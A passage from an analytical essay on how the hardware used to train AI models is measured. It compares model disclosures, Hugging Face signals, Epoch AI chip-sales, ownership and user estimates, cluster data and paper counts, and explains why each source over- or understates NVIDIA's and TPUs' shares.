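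The 68% figure could be too high or too low. CUDA is so common in machine-learning code that NVIDIA users can reveal their hardware without meaning to, which would inflate the figure. But Google and Huawei have a commercial interest in naming their own chips, and developers with smuggled NVIDIA chips have good reason not to name them, both of which would lower it. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

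The researchers found no signal for "more than 40%" of models, and the results also depend on the exact share. If that share were 45%, the maximum would rise to 86% and the share among models with a signal would rise to 74%.

Classification errors widen the range further. About 745 models had signals for other makers. If developers had trained half of those on NVIDIA chips and later converted them for other hardware, the maximum would be 90%. The minimum would fall to 33% if a fifth of the NVIDIA signals were wrong.

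These figures are all shares of popular downloadable models. Downloads probably favour models small enough for people to run themselves, so the sample is weak evidence about which chips were used to train the largest closed models.

### When an assumption becomes evidence

If an analyst only assumed which hardware a model was trained on, such as TPUs for a Google model, counting that model makes the evidence for the assumption look stronger than it is.

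Suppose Google describes 20 models and names TPUs for eight, NVIDIA chips for two and no hardware for the other ten. The share trained on TPUs could then be anywhere from 40% to 90%. An analyst who assumes TPUs for the ten unknown models would record 18 out of 20, or 90%, which is the highest share the evidence allows. A table showing only that figure would hide the uncertainty, and another analyst might then cite it as a reason to assume TPUs for Google's next model.

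The assumption about Google is usually reasonable, but Google also has many NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned NVIDIA chips with the computing power of 1.2 million H100s, about a quarter of its total computing power. Google rents some of these to customers, so that share isn't an estimate of how often its own researchers use NVIDIA chips.

A dataset of training runs should record whether the developer, a third party or the analyst identified the hardware. Epoch AI's notes fields may contain this information, but they are free text, and according to Epoch AI's guide to the fields, only 45% of the models have notes. A count of hardware use should include only chips named in a public source, with secondhand reports, such as those about GPT-4, in a separate column.

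### DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer's hardware can change between models. DeepSeek named NVIDIA's H800 as the training chip for V3. For V4, Hugging Face cites reports of a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek hasn't disclosed any training on Huawei's Ascend chips in its model cards or technical reports. Assuming that DeepSeek kept the same hardware would miss Huawei's possible role.

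Reports also describe DeepSeek serving V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950. Because these reports concern inference, they don't justify recording the Ascend 950 as V4's training chip. Some relevant information about Chinese developers appears only in Chinese-language announcements, which an English search would miss.

According to Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had public links to NVIDIA chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Neither company discloses which chips it used for each model, or in what proportions. A map of companies and chips can therefore include all six links without showing how much either company depends on each type of chip.

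The mix of chips seems to differ greatly between AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power, with a 90% interval of 35% to 70%. It treats all of OpenAI's capacity as NVIDIA chips because OpenAI "predominantly" uses them.

Amazon has deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic is probably the largest user. If Anthropic trained a Claude model on hundreds of thousands of them without naming the chip, the run would not be documented as using Trainium2. Among Epoch AI's closed notable models, the only Trainium example the Hugging Face researchers mention is Nova Pro, an Amazon model trained on both Trainium and NVIDIA chips.

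### Chip sales

Sales data avoid the problem of disclosure by model developers, because they come mostly from the companies that make and sell chips. For NVIDIA, the basic calculation is:

Chips sold = AI computing revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly 80% to the H100 and H200, at an average price of about $28,200:

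$102.3 billion × 0.8 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's fuller model gives about 2.7 million for 2024. Its totals up to October 2025 are 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips, compared with the 4 million and 3 million that Huang disclosed. Errors of 8% and 15% are small beside the uncertainty in the Hugging Face results. (Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, much as Amazon counted the two GPUs on a K80.)

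There is less evidence for other makers. Google doesn't publish TPU sales, so Epoch AI estimates how much of the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, comes from Google and divides that by an estimated price per chip. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascend chips. Its first estimate for Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed.

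Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, the companies it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which NVIDIA sold over 13 million, or about two-thirds. TPU sales have since grown fast, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

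These figures count deliveries. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and a delivered chip may wait weeks or months for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter, which reduces the 20 million H100-equivalents sold to about 16 million in operation. Sales figures also don't distinguish chips used for training from those used for inference.

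### Owners

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing the sales among buyers. NVIDIA has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of NVIDIA's data-centre sales from 11% to about 13% for 2025 because Meta's spending was growing quickly.

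Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These ownership figures are a poor guide to who trains models, because Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore count as owning almost none of the hardware they use.

Idle stock can also make ownership figures confusing. The figures leave out NVIDIA's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. For the cloud company CoreWeave, Epoch AI adds chips that the company had bought but not yet switched on. The documentation puts these at 79,000, but the totals of 497,000 GPUs in use and 520,000 owned differ by only 23,000. The 79,000 figure is probably all the chips CoreWeave needed for the next quarter.

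Smuggling makes the figures for China especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in mainland China obtained 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of NVIDIA chips in violation of US export rules in 2024 and 2025. It puts official NVIDIA sales to China since 2022 at 400,000, and Huawei's chips over 2024 and 2025 at about 710,000.

| NVIDIA chips included | NVIDIA's share of NVIDIA and Huawei capacity in China |
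|---|---|
| Official sales only | 36% |
| Official sales and the low smuggling estimate | 50% |
| Official sales and the high smuggling estimate | 74% |

Huawei has about a quarter of the capacity even in the last row, yet very few Chinese developers have documented training on Ascend chips. Developers may use the chips mainly for inference, or train on them without disclosing it. The table also leaves out NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including them would raise NVIDIA's share of the capacity these companies use.

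### Users

Epoch AI's estimates of chip users come closest to measuring what AI developers have available. They include rented chips and cover research, training and inference. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives these figures:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
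| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of its data centres |

The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. Most of the world's AI chips were therefore used by other organizations, or by other parts of Google and Meta. A complete list of the models these five developers trained would give little information about how those chips were used.

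OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, but not which chips it used. To estimate its computing power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added NVIDIA chips each year in roughly the same mix that NVIDIA sold, allowing for delivery delays. The assumed mix can greatly affect the estimate because newer chips do more work per watt. One megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s, which together have the computing power of 1,210 H100s.

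This makes the result useless as evidence that OpenAI uses NVIDIA chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which supports the total but doesn't show who made the chips. NVIDIA's annual report is better evidence. It mentions that cloud purchases by an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed meaningfully to NVIDIA's revenue.

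The estimate for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's statement to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or capacity added late in the year might explain the difference, or the power figure might be too high. The uncertain share of Trainium2 matters less, since raising it from 20% to 80% lowers Anthropic's total by only 15%.

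### Clusters

Cluster data show which chips are installed at particular sites. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, using company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. They estimate that their data cover 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. The data cover TPUs poorly because Google seldom publicises where it installs them.

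Pilz and colleagues also used Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to find clusters. Some agreement between the two datasets is therefore automatic, since a paper that mentions 10,000 A100s can lead to both an entry for a cluster and a link from that cluster to a model.

Even so, the two datasets differ on when the H100 became the main chip. It supplied more than half of the computing power in the cluster data by July 2024. By the end of that month, Epoch AI had linked only seven notable models to the H100, compared with 79 for the A100. Among new models since the start of the year, seven were linked to the A100 and six to the H100. Over the following year, 17 more were linked to the H100 and six to the A100. Documented runs eventually show a change of hardware, but someone using them to track current chips would have noticed this one months late.

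Two newer sources depend less on model papers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026, much better coverage than the cluster data had. Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where chips go, and reports that 72% of the computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In the cluster data, those shares were 75% and 15% in early 2025. Customs records probably undercount chips that reach China, because smugglers don't declare the real destination.

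### How the choice of measure changes the TPU share

The bias in documented use doesn't always favour NVIDIA. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* counts research papers by the chips their authors used, while Epoch AI's chart of notable models covers six types of chip, including two generations of TPU. Comparing them with the sales data gives three very different shares for Google's TPUs:

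| Measure | Period | TPU share |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers that use a known chip | 2024 | About 3.5% |
| Computing power sold | To the end of 2024 | About 9% |
| Computing power sold | To the end of 2025 | About 19% |
| Links between notable models and six types of chip | To mid-2025 | 28% |

A count of papers gives a small university project as much weight as a large company's model, and few universities have TPUs. Google, however, has published many notable models and often named the TPUs it used, which raises TPUs' share of the links. The last row also omits all chips other than those six.

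Counting papers therefore understates TPUs' share of the world's computing power, while counting notable models overstates it. An analyst with only one of these counts couldn't tell from it whether the estimated share was too high or too low.
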